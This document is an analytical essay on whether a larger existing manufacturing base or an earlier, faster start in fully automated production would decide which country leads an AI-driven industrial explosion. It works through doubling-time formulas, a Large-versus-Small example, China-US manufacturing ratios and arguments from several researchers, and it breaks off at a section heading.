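# Industrial head start or faster growth: what decides who leads once automated production compounds

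## Why the size of industry might matter less once machines build machines

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production that could begin once AI and machines can build the machines that do the work. Countries have industrialised quickly before, but they all needed people to run their equipment, and factories cannot make more workers. Without that limit, the speed of growth would depend on how quickly industrial equipment can make more of itself. Researchers who have tried to calculate that speed think an economy might double in a year or two, compared with a few decades for rich economies today.

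Fast growth can outweigh a large difference in starting size, so an existing manufacturing base might matter less than it seems. Even if a country has three times its rival's factories, mines and power plants, the rival might end up ahead by starting explosive growth a little sooner or growing a little faster.

### Stock and output

Industrial stock is the productive equipment and structures a country has installed, such as factories, machine tools, power plants, mines and robots. Output is what the country makes with them in a year. People often confuse the two because a country with a lot of one generally has a lot of the other. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. (The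 note prints billions, but the amounts make sense only as trillions.) The equipment and buildings were therefore worth roughly two years of output.

An economy can consume its output or invest it in equipment, and its stock of equipment grows only when it adds more than wears out. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, works through the consequences for an automated economy. He writes that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

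Suppose, using round numbers invented to fit those proportions, that an economy has a stock of equipment worth 200 and makes 100 a year with it. It consumes 80 and puts 20 into equipment, of which 15 replaces worn-out machines. The stock grows by 5 a year, or 2.5 percent, and at that pace it doubles in about 28 years.

Rich countries don't invest most of their income in new factories, mainly because they wouldn't have enough workers to run them. If a town with a thousand workers and one machine for each builds a second thousand machines, it has no extra workers to run them, and output rises only as far as each worker can make use of a second machine. Better-equipped workers do produce more, but the gain shrinks with every round of building, so a society that kept investing most of its income this way would give up consumption for very little.

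China's manufacturing grew quickly while the country had a reserve of labour to draw on. *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, a data tracker from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts average growth at 12 percent a year from 1995 to 2015. Workers moved in huge numbers from farming into new factories on the coast, and foreign investment and easier access to export markets helped to employ them. A country can grow this way only as long as it has people to move. Even with this labour, in one of the fastest industrial expansions on record, output took about six years to double.

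### A workforce that factories can build

Full automation here means that machines and AI can do every task needed to produce more machines, such as construction, machining, assembly and mining, along with the engineering and management behind them. A fully automated economy could still employ human doctors, lawyers and babysitters because, as Binder points out, those jobs don't affect how fast industry can expand.

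Binder defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI able to do the work that humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI would affect physical work too, because what robots have lacked is cheap, competent control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines with human operators did skilled work long ago, such as the remote manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. An AI that could do every job a person can do from a desk, including jobs that require spatial reasoning and real-time reactions, would be able to control robots in the same way.

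The cost looks manageable too. Binder compares a $30,000 robot with human labour at $30 an hour. The robot costs as much as a thousand hours of that labour, which it could complete in about six weeks by working around the clock. This is a best case, since it leaves out power, repairs and the building that houses the robot, and assumes the robot matches a person hour for hour. But a robot that fell well short of this could still be worth buying.

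Robots then differ from other equipment because they can run machines that would otherwise stand idle. The town with a thousand workers can build its second thousand machines and a thousand robots to run them. Output doubles, and the town can use the larger output to build more. Forethought describes an array of factories that replicate collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot needs to copy itself. A robot arm contains motors, the motors contain copper, and the copper comes from a mine that needs excavators and electricity. The array must include a machine for every step, so that no step needs a person.

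That last condition sounds fragile, because a few tasks may resist automation. Binder answers that people freed from other work by machines can do those tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and he expects that someone would have found a way to automate the rest by then. This seems right for tasks that many people can learn. It works less well if the remaining task belongs to a small group of specialists whose skill takes a decade to acquire. Freed warehouse workers could not help much with such a task, so production would reach its ceiling sooner.

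AI could also raise output without machines building machines. Forethought imagines an earlier stage in which people still do the physical work but AI systems direct them, watching through cameras and phones and giving advice in real time. Its rough guess is that individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the number of people in manual work. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. This increase would happen only once, because after everyone works as well as people can, output stops rising unless the number of people grows.

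### Doubling time

Growth that feeds on itself in this way is exponential. The stock grows by the same proportion in each period, so the amount it adds keeps increasing. This growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time, the time stock or output takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, a stock of 1 grows to 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten. A stock that added 1 each year would reach 4 after three years and 11 after ten.

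The doubling time is T = 0.693/g, where g is the continuous yearly growth rate and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 2.5 percent growth, T is 0.693/0.025, or about 28 years, the figure given earlier for the invented economy.

The growth rate itself depends on three things. Write K for the stock, Y for yearly output, s for the share of output that goes into new equipment, and d for the share of the stock that wears out each year. Then

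g = s × (Y/K) − d.

In the invented economy, Y/K is 0.5, s is 0.2 and d is 0.075, which gives the 2.5 percent. If the same economy put four-fifths of its output into equipment, its growth rate would rise to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.075, or 32.5 percent, and its doubling time would fall to a little over two years. It would grow faster because it used more of its machines to make machines, even though the machines were no better than before.

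Today an economy that tried this would fail, because it would have too few workers for the new machines and Y/K would drop. Full automation allows Y/K to hold steady while K grows, which is also why Binder can leave new inventions out of his calculation. Standard growth theory holds that a country at the technological frontier needs new ideas to keep growing, but it assumes that workers cannot be manufactured. The invented numbers are only an illustration. Binder's own calculation, from detailed American data, gives a doubling time of roughly a year, and Forethought reaches the same order of magnitude with a cruder method. By comparison, Forethought notes, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

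### Large and Small

Two imaginary countries, Large and Small, have industrial stocks of 300 and 100. They are otherwise alike, and both can trade, invent and build.

Today, Large's position is very secure. If both countries grow at 2.5 percent a year, both double in 28 years and Large is still three times the size of Small. If Small grows at 3.5 percent instead, it needs about 110 years to catch up. People planning for war or trade ten or twenty years ahead can treat the ratio as more or less fixed.

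Now suppose that production becomes fully automatic in both countries on the same day and then doubles every year in each. The ratio stays at three, while Large's absolute lead grows from 200 at the start to 400 after one year and 1,600 after three.

Small can close the gap by starting earlier or growing faster. If Large has not yet begun, Small erases a three-to-one lead in a little more than one and a half doublings. If both start on the same day but Small grows faster, it will eventually catch up, however small it was to begin with, as long as it keeps the faster rate. Something else may decide who leads before then, though. Large may instead grow faster than Small because of its size, or copy whatever gave Small its early start. Large's 300 also may not count in full, since its factories were laid out for human workers.

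The stakes are partly military. Binder thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce a rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no workers in the arms plants and ever fewer soldiers to use the weapons. Population used to limit how much a small state could arm, but it would matter much less. Forethought likewise thinks that if the industrial explosion is fast, the nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Both arguments depend on how much industry each country has when it matters, not on Small having a small population.

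### China and the United States

Large and Small stand for China, which has the world's biggest manufacturing base, and the United States, which many observers think leads in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) put China's share of the world's manufacturing value added at about 28 percent and the United States' share at about 17 percent.

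Value added is what factories sell minus what they pay for materials and parts. By that measure China leads the United States by about 1.6 to 1, with $4.7 trillion in 2024 against $2.9 trillion, according to Thomas in *U.S. Production*, a page of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Other counts come closer to the three-to-one ratio between Large and Small. Galvin (2026), in *U.S. Should Substantially Boost Support for Manufacturing USA Program*, a news release from the US National Academies, gives China around 35 percent of "gross world manufacturing" and the United States 12 percent. The gap is probably wider there because a gross count includes the parts and materials that factories buy from one another, and China makes a great many of those. Three to one is therefore a fair round number for the contest, though toward the high end.

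These figures all measure yearly output, not industrial stock. They also count every kind of manufacturing alike, whether or not it could help to build more industry. In Thomas's breakdown for 2025, food, drink and tobacco make up about 12 percent of American manufacturing value added and machinery only about 6 percent, but machinery would matter far more to an economy trying to multiply its factories. China's advantage does extend to many of the industries that matter for this. According to *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, China leads in seven of ten advanced industries. The United States leads in IT and information services, a category much broader than frontier AI, with 36.1 percent of world output. But CSIS reports that China's chip industry still imports critical manufacturing equipment,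 and automated production would need a great many chips.

Full automation is still an assumption in these arguments. Binder, who thinks the explosion would follow from AGI almost as a matter of accounting, also writes that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, because physical work covers a wider range of tasks and the data for it are expensive to gather. Binder also complains, though, that economists mostly decline to consider full automation. He cites a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. He says the laureate reached it by in effect freezing AI at its 2023 abilities.

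Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and the ratio of Large's industry to Small's could be quite different by the later date. China's share of world manufacturing, by CSIS's count, rose from under 9 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2023.

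## How a lead in size converts into a lead in time

A country that is ahead in size is also ahead in time, because its rival still has to grow to that size. Large, with an industrial stock of 300, is ahead of Small, with 100, by however long Small takes to triple. At today's growth rates that is more than a generation. In an economy that doubled every year it would be 19 months. The calculations here are original, not published estimates, but anyone can check them with a calculator and little more than the definition of a doubling time.

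### Both countries start together

If Large and Small automate fully on the same day and then grow at the same pace, Large stays three times the size of Small, however fast they grow. After t years Large has 300 × 2^(t/T) and Small has 100 × 2^(t/T), so the growth factor cancels when one is divided by the other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about the American and British economies, whose eightfold gap in output would never change if both grew at the same exponential rate.

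An economy that doubles every year soon consists almost entirely of new factories, but its starting stock still matters because the new factories came from the old ones. Large had three times as many machines building machines as Small in the first year, so it had three times as many in each later year. After five years Large has 9,600 units of stock and Small has 3,200, even though Large's original 300 units make up only about 3 percent of its total.

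Equal growth rates are a reasonable assumption because the formula g = s × (Y/K) − d has no term for size. Large has three times as much output to invest, but it also has three times as much stock to enlarge, so the same share of output gives the same percentage growth. Binder's longer technical treatment, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), supports this assumption. He calculates a maximum growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given techniques can expand if it reinvests all its output. That rate depends on production methods, and a rapidly growing economy approaches it in the long run whatever mix of industries it began with. His results for other rich countries are comparable to the American one.

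A shorter doubling time reduces the number of years by which Small trails Large. With a doubling time of 25 years, Small is today where Large was 40 years ago. With a doubling time of one year, the lag is 19 months. Large could stop growing for a decade and still be ahead in the first case, but in the second, a two-year pause would put it behind.

### Small starts first

Now let Small's automated production begin to compound D years before Large's. When Large finally starts, it still has 300, ignoring for the moment whatever ordinary growth it managed while it waited. Small has 100 × 2^(D/T). With R for the size ratio, which is three here, Small's stock as a fraction of Large's is

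2^(D/T) / R.

The two are equal when 2^(D/T) = R, which means

D = T × log2(R).

The term log2(R) is the number of doublings it takes to grow from 1 to R. For a threefold lead it is 1.585, so Small needs a head start of 1.585 doubling times to draw level.

If T is one year, a one-year head start brings Small to 200, or two-thirds of Large's size. A head start of 19 months brings it level with Large, and two years bring it to 400 against 300. Binder remarks that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. That is true if the rivals started out equal, but against a rival three times its size, Small would end up only a third ahead. From then on the countries grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at four to three and Small's lead is as stable as Large's was.

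The value of a given head start is very sensitive to the doubling time T. If Small starts one year early, it reaches 47 percent of Large's size when T is two years and 67 percent when T is one year. When T is six months, Small ends up a third larger than Large, and when T is three months, more than five times as large. Each halving of T squares the factor by which Small grows during its year alone, from 2 to 4 to 16, while Large's initial size advantage stays threefold. A start gap D exactly cancels a size ratio R at the break-even doubling time T = D / log2(R).

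The table gives the worth of a threefold lead at several doubling times. One of its rows already describes a real industry. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output of robots doubles about every three years on average across all categories, though the speed varies a great deal between them. (The number of robots in use grows more slowly than the number made each year.)

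| Doubling time | A comparable pace | What a threefold lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | A rich economy today, roughly | 40 years |
| 5 years | A little faster than Chinese manufacturing from 1995 to 2015 | 7.9 years |
| 3 years | Robot production now, on Epoch AI's average | 4.8 years |
| 2 years | Full automation with moderate saving, in *The AI Industrial Explosion* | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | Full automation with nearly everything reinvested, on Binder's estimate | 19 months |
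| 1 week | An extreme case | 11 days |

Forethought finds it plausible that at the limit of technology an economy's cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could each double in "mere weeks", which makes the one-week row less far-fetched. An 11-day lead would be very short, and whichever country started first would leave the other behind before most governments could meet to discuss it.

These figures assume that Large doesn't grow while it waits to start, but it would keep growing at something like 2.5 percent a year. If Small doubles every year, this raises the head start it needs only from 19.0 months to 19.7. With a five-year doubling time, the head start rises from 7.9 years to 9.7. With a 25-year doubling time, it rises from 40 years to about 400, because Small would grow at 2.8 percent a year against Large's 2.5. The 40 years in the table are still a fair measure of how far behind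 Small is, but a 40-year head start at that growth rate would not close the gap.

### One country grows faster

The corrected figures come from a more general formula, for two countries that grow at different rates. Call the rates gS for Small and gL for Large. After t years Small has 100 × e^(gS × t) and Large has 300 × e^(gL × t). They are equal when e^((gS − gL) × t) = 3, or for any size ratio when

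t = ln(R) / (gS − gL).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(3) is 1.10. The formula depends only on the size ratio and the difference between the rates. If gS is no larger than gL, Small never catches up.

Growth rates could differ simply because one society consumes more than another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.8 a year, a doubling time of about ten months. One country saves everything and grows at 0.8, while the other saves half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has twice the production of the second, or more exactly e^0.8, about 2.2 times. The 0.4 rate also fits Binder's statement elsewhere that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

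Halving the investment share cuts growth by more than half if the country must first replace worn-out machines. With wear of 7.5 percent a year, a country that could grow at a rate of 0.8 by investing all its output would grow at only 0.36 by investing half. The example is exact if "half" means half of what is left after replacement.

If Small saves everything and grows at 0.8 a year, while Large saves half and grows at 0.4, a threefold lead lasts 1.10/0.4, or 2.75 years. By then Small has grown ninefold and Large threefold, and both have 900. After another 2.75 years Small is three times the size of Large. The rates could just as easily be reversed, in which case the gap widens from the start and Large is nine times Small's size after 2.75 years. The size of a country's industry doesn't determine whether it will consume less than the other. Binder expects competition to push both towards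 reinvesting most of their output, which would keep their growth rates close together.

If Small grows only slightly faster than Large, it must grow a great deal before it catches up. If Small grows at 0.8 and Large at 0.7, Small needs 11 years, compared with about a century at today's rates, but its industry must grow more than 6,500-fold in that time. The number of doublings Small needs is log2(R) / (1 − gL/gS), so it depends on how large the difference in growth rates is relative to Small's own rate. Small needs a little over three doublings if Large grows half as fast, and almost thirteen if Large grows seven-eighths as fast.

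A forecast across thirteen doublings is not credible. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times today's size, only two doublings away, would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Binder also thinks that within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and that whatever technology they built would radically change production. The rates in the formula would no longer apply. A modest edge in growth is therefore much less useful to Small than "it will eventually catch up" suggests, because the economies would have changed beyond recognition before it did.

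A head start and a faster growth rate can also favor different sides. Suppose Small starts four years before Large but consumes half its output and grows at 0.4, while Large, once it starts, reinvests everything and grows at 0.8. When Large starts, Small's stock is 495 and Large's is 300. Large draws level 15 months later. The four-year head start gave Small a one-time gain, multiplying its stock by almost five, while Large's stock keeps rising relative to Small's for as long as Large grows faster. To keep its lead, Small would have to consume less as soon as Large appeared.

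### A lead in size as a delay

Suppose the speed at which a country's stock grows depends only on how much stock it has, as in exponential growth and many other cases. Large and Small then follow the same path, with Small at an earlier point. Large's lead in time is how long Small needs to reach Large's present size. From that size, Small will grow exactly as Large did, so the lead in time never changes.

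If f(K) is the yearly addition to a stock of size K, the delay is the integral of dK/f(K) from Small's stock to Large's. With exponential growth, f(K) is g × K and the integral is ln(R)/g, which equals T × log2(R). This is why the parity formula and the 19-month lag give the same number.

The ratio between the countries need not stay constant, though. Suppose each country's stock doubles every year until it reaches 400 and every two years after that, perhaps because the country has used up its cheap oil and must build a more expensive power system. Large reaches 400 after five months and slows down, while Small keeps growing fast until it reaches 400 after two years. By then Large has 693, so its lead has shrunk from a factor of 3 to 1.7, but Small is still 19 months behind. If growth sped up with size instead, the ratio would grow and the delay would still stay the same.

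The rule fails if something other than a country's own stock affects its growth. If the countries drew on the same oilfields, Large could exhaust them and slow Small down early. Growth can also depend on the date. Suppose AI able to automate everything becomes available everywhere at once, and both countries go from doubling every 25 years to doubling every year. The ratio stays at three because they speed up together, but the delay falls from 40 years to 19 months. If instead each country could automate only once its industry had reached Large's present size, Small would wait 40 years to automate, and by then Large would have doubled about 40 times.

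What triggers automated growth therefore matters at least as much as how fast the growth is. If the trigger reaches both countries on the same date, Large keeps its full lead in size but loses most of its lead in years. A trigger that depends on the quality of a country's AI could come to Small first, while one that depends on having enough factories could come to Large decades earlier. Binder's view is closest to the same-date case, since he expects that AGI would be enough to start the growth and that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere.

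### Disputes about the ratio

China's lead over the United States in manufacturing is 1.6 to one by value added, nearly three to one by gross output, and far larger by some physical measures. In 2016 the St. Louis Fed's *China's Rapid Rise* put China's crude steel output at eight times the American level. Depending on the measure, almost any ratio between 1.5 and eight to one is defensible.

These disagreements matter less than they seem to, because the parity formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. Each doubling of the ratio adds only one doubling time to the lead.

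| Size ratio | Doublings | Worth if T = 25 years | Worth if T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 25 years | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.6 | 40 years | 19 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 58 years | 28 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 83 years | 40 months |

A tenfold lead in size converts to about twice as much time as a threefold lead. A country that thought a rival's industry was three times as large as its own, when it was really six times, would underestimate the rival's lead by one doubling time. That is 25 years at today's pace, or one year if industry doubles yearly.

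Converting leads in size into leads in time narrows the differences between measures, but a fourfold range remains. China's lead is three doublings in steel output and 0.7 of a doubling in value added. At a doubling time of one year, those leads would be three years and about eight months, a difference that could easily determine whether the head start is long enough. Neither figure is decisive, because a lead in steel would not make up for a shortage of machine tools or chips.

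The lead in time is proportional to the doubling time, so uncertainty about the doubling time isn't compressed the way uncertainty about the size ratio is. After allowing for mining costs and construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times from nine months, if every plant works every hour of the week, to about 2.2 years, if the economy runs less intensively and people consume a good part of its output. A threefold lead in size would be worth 14 months at the short end and three and a half years at the long end. This range makes the lead in time about as uncertain as not knowing whether the size ratio is two or seven.

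Economists also usually measure such gaps in logarithms. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND researcher Sytsma (2026) models a leading and a following bloc in a race to deploy AGI and measures the gap between their incomes per head as ln(yL) − ln(yF). On this scale, the separate contributions of better technology, wider use of it and more capital can be added together. Sytsma marks out cases in which the leader's income per head becomes a hundred times the follower's, which amounts to 6.6 doublings that the follower fails to match. If the leader's income doubled every year while the follower's stood still, a gap that large would open in under seven years.

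### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas hold T constant from the first day of full automation. In practice, an economy starts with the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that shifting to a better mix would take the United States several years. A country that spent its whole head start on this shift would gain much less than 2^(D/T).

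They also treat each country's stock as a single quantity, so that 300 is worth three times 100 whatever it consists of. This overstates Large's lead if many of its factories make clothes or suit only human workers. It could understate the lead if Large has most of the machinery that makes other machinery, because the true ratio would then be higher than the one in the output statistics.

Another assumption is that size has no effect on the growth rate. This assumption matters a lot in Sytsma's simulations, which fall into two groups. In one, the spread of technology and the slow pace of investment shrink an early lead until it disappears. In the other, wider use of AI produces better AI and higher income pays for more hardware, so even a modest lead grows into overwhelming dominance. The overtaking formula still describes the gap at any moment in either group, but gS − gL changes as the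 gap does and can change sign.

The conversion also assumes that growth stays in the country where it begins. The calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are for a closed economy with no exports. If the two countries traded, Small could buy Large's machines. Forethought argues that countries that trade extensively behave more like one economy, and that a country behind the frontier can adopt technologies that others worked hard to develop. D might then be shorter than the time between the two countries' first breakthroughs, and the ratio of industry within their borders might not match the ratio of industry each could use.

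Finally, the formulas leave out anything the countries might do to each other. Forethought sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead. Large would have a reason to consider force, because while Small was still smaller, Large could work out when Small would pass it. With a doubling time of a year, that would happen less than two years after Small's start.

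## The case that growth rate and start date decide

People who think an early start matters most can accept that a rival has three times as many factories. They argue that once industry doubles every year, those extra factories make up for only a short delay in starting. As Binder puts it, a two-year head start means four times the production.

Binder makes the claim in an argument about war. He calculates growth from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and war planners paid for his tables to learn how fast industry could switch to arms. Binder writes that because automated arms plants need no workers, a state with few people but autonomous industry "could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one". He adds that many countries have enough raw materials for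 an enormous industrial base if it can run without workers.

This compares a country that has automated with one that hasn't. It explains why no government would want to be late to automate, but it doesn't settle which of two automated countries would lead.

Binder also doubts that a country could safely choose to wait. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States renounced them and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both held back, they would have to stop every other country from developing or importing the technology. Binder argued in a podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), that competition makes restraint unstable. Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion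 is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair complaint about a forecast, but it matters less for an argument about a race, because a government might move early if it merely feared that its rival could start an industrial explosion.

A few years of slow adoption can affect who leads an industrial explosion. At one doubling a year, a country that adopts the technology three years later than an equal rival ends up an eighth of the rival's size. Binder calls such a delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over when AGI arrives, which may be right about whether the explosion will happen.

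### The seed model

Binder has a simple model of how an automated economy could get going, and it gives this view its best mathematical support. Investors set up a fully automated sector inside an ordinary economy. The ordinary economy produces Y a year, and a share s of that goes into the new sector as a seed. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its stock K grows at the rate g on its own. Here g is the maximum growth rate, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* computes from the input-output tables. K counts only the automated equipment, and it increases each year by gK + sY. Starting from nothing, after t years it is

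K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Let k be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The automated sector produces as much as the whole ordinary economy when K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled, which happens at

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s).

About 13 percent of American output currently goes into structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough ceiling for s, the share of output invested in the automated sector, because most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that the sector couldn't use. He finds that total output doubles in about five years if s is 13 percent, and in about twelve years even if s is only 0.1 percent.

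The table uses g = 0.65 and k = 4 because these values come close to both of Binder's results and keep the arithmetic easy. A growth rate of 0.65 means a doubling time of about 13 months.

| Share of output invested (s) | gk/s | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 20 | 4.7 |
| 6.5% | 40 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 260 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 2,600 | 12.1 |

The share s matters little because the automated sector soon provides most of its own investment. A seed half as large gives half as much automated stock at every date, but the stock doubles every 13 months, so the smaller project reaches any given size only about 13 months later. Cutting the seed by a factor of 130 delays the project by about seven doubling times. Because the delay depends on the number of doublings, s appears only inside a logarithm.

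The same reasoning applies to a country's size. In the formula for K, the share s and the output Y appear only as a product, so a country with a third of its rival's output could match its rival's seed by investing three times the share. Even with the same share, it loses little time. If each country invests 13 percent of its output, Large needs 4.7 years to build an automated sector as productive as its present economy. Small, with a third of Large's output, needs 6.3 years to build a sector of that same size, and a country with a hundredth of Large's output would need 11.7 years.

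But seven years is a long delay when countries are competing for the lead. The delay is small compared with the size of the cut because it depends on the logarithm of the cut, but the logarithm doesn't reduce the ratio between two countries' stocks of automated equipment. If two otherwise identical countries begin on the same day, one investing 13 percent and the other 0.1 percent, the first will have 130 times as much automated equipment on every later date. Investment can therefore have a weak effect on the date of the first doubling and still have a very strong effect on who leads.

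The model also favors the early starter because its automated sector grows at top speed from the first day. It leaves out the slow shift to a better mix of industries, which Binder's more detailed model includes.

Even in the simple version, an early start takes time to show up in total output. After two years with a 13 percent seed, the automated sector adds only about 13 percent to the country's existing output. If an equal rival then begins, the early starter's total output is about 1.4 times the rival's two years later, and nearly three times after four more years. The fourfold gap in Binder's remark applies to economies that are already doubling yearly, and the economy of a country two years into building its first robot factories is not yet growing that fast.

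### Faster growth and better weapons

Some people who hold this view expect shorter doubling times than Binder does. Introducing its 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, 80,000 Hours describes a machine economy that copies all its components. It suggests that a copy every few months could be a conservative estimate, because some complex biological systems replicate in days. A country that stayed out would face rivals with economies ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as large as its own. If the countries started out equal and output doubled every three months, the tenfold gap would open after ten months and the thousandfold gap after two and a half years. With yearly doubling, the thousandfold gap would take ten years. Living things show that fast replication is physically possible, but they don't need the copper mines and chip factories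 that a machine economy does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a slower version of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought it plausible that automated labour would raise growth to tens of percent a year. He wrote that within at most a decade, "the GDP of those with the lead would trounce those ...".

If the leader grew at 30 percent a year, its economy would be nearly 14 times as large after ten years, while a rival growing at 2.5 percent would be 1.3 times as large. A leader that began at a third of its rival's size would finish 3.6 times as large as the rival, so the claim holds if the rival never speeds up. But if the rival reaches 30 percent growth two years after the leader, the leader gains only a factor of 1.6 from its head start, which isn't enough to overcome the rival's threefold lead in size. That would take a head start of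 more than four and a half years.

But Aschenbrenner expected leaders to win mainly through better weapons. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human scientists, could be just as decisive, because superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He thought even a lead of months might be enough.

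This argument depends less on doubling times, since a country with far better weapons may not need more of them. But the leader still has to turn research into working weapons before its lead runs out, which requires factories that can build new designs, such as drone swarms.

Aschenbrenner also thought China could compete, partly because it could "outbuild" the United States. He expected power and construction to limit the largest AI training clusters more than chips would, and he noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If he was right, the size of a country's industry could help decide when its explosion starts.

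### Could a small country outgrow the world?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has taken the argument furthest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a fixed lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for complete world domination. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have taken over the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. A three-year lead would give the same advantage if progress ran ten times faster, and a lead of under four months would do so if it ran a hundred times faster.

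He presented this as an argument by analogy and later wrote that it contained a big mistake. In a revised version, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still thought there was a reasonable chance that one project could get such an advantage. He argued that a single company can hoard its ideas better than a whole economy can, and that rivals would have only months or years to steal them.

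Commenting in 2025 on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo applied the idea to industry. He wrote that "even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world" if it had a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and if other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo or blockade. He put the necessary lead at "Years definitely, months maybe". He wasn't sure a blockade would work, and said it depended on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy.

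Pressed for an example, he named China and, more tentatively, Israel with a six-month lead. He imagined Israel selling software, drugs and films that no one else could match, then spending the income on minerals and on converting factories to make robots. By the time others had comparable AI, Israel would have more than half of the world's production that was useful for further growth. He first gave Israel 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States over ten times as much, but he dropped that version as he wrote it because the United States would catch up quickly. He described the replacement, in which the United States simply needs six more months to get superintelligence, as unlikely.

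Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, accepted that a country could outgrow everyone else if it got more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of AI's burst of self-improvement. But he doubted that physical capital would be doubling in under three months that early. He also expected companies such as ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, to demand a large share of the profits. ASML could refuse to deal with the leader, wait six months and sell to the laggard instead.

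A country with a hundredth of its rival's industrial stock would need extremely fast growth to catch up within six months. It would have to double its stock 6.6 times, or once every 27 days. If it doubled every three months, it would reach only 4 percent of the rival's stock in that time. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to catch up with the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Davidson said he would bet against such speeds immediately after AGI, though he later found them more plausible for the period after the intelligence explosion.

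Buying from abroad lowers the requirement somewhat, and Israel gets started this way in Kokotajlo's scenario. The plan fails if the sellers refuse, so his condition about embargoes is essential.

### What the view has to assume

A head start can decide who leads only if it is long compared with the doubling time. The table shows the largest size ratio that a head start would offset in several of these cases, assuming that the rival does not grow until it starts and then grows just as fast.

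| Case | Head start | Doubling time | Size ratio cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | 2 years | 1 year | 4 |
| Aschenbrenner's pace, taken as 30 percent a year | 2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 |
| A copy every few months, taken as three | 2 years | 3 months | 256 |
| Kokotajlo's six-month lead, with monthly doubling | 6 months | 1 month | 64 |
| The same lead at Binder's pace | 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 |

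In the fourth row, a six-month lead in AI could make up for a 64-fold disadvantage. In the last row, six months can't make up for China's present 1.6-to-one lead over the United States in manufacturing value added. A head start in AI would also have to become an equally long head start in production.

If the start gap is too short, the early starter must grow faster than its rival and keep doing so. This would happen most simply if the rival refused to automate at all. In the seed model with a 13 percent seed, Small would match Large's output in 5.7 years if Large's output stayed constant. Binder argues, however, that such a refusal would not last, because the temptation to automate would never fade. A lasting difference in saving is also unlikely, since competition would push both countries to reinvest.

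That leaves technology as the most plausible source of a lasting advantage. The leader's AI would have to keep improving its robots and factories faster than the rival could copy the improvements. If the rival could copy them within a year, the leader would keep only about a year's advantage, which amounts to a factor of two when industry doubles yearly.

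## The case that the existing industrial base decides

A country that doubles its output relative to a rival's will still be behind if the rival started three times as large. Many observers of Chinese manufacturing doubt that the leader in AI would gain even that much. They expect AI to spread quickly and each stage of automation to build on the plants, workers and suppliers a country already has.

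### The length of an American lead

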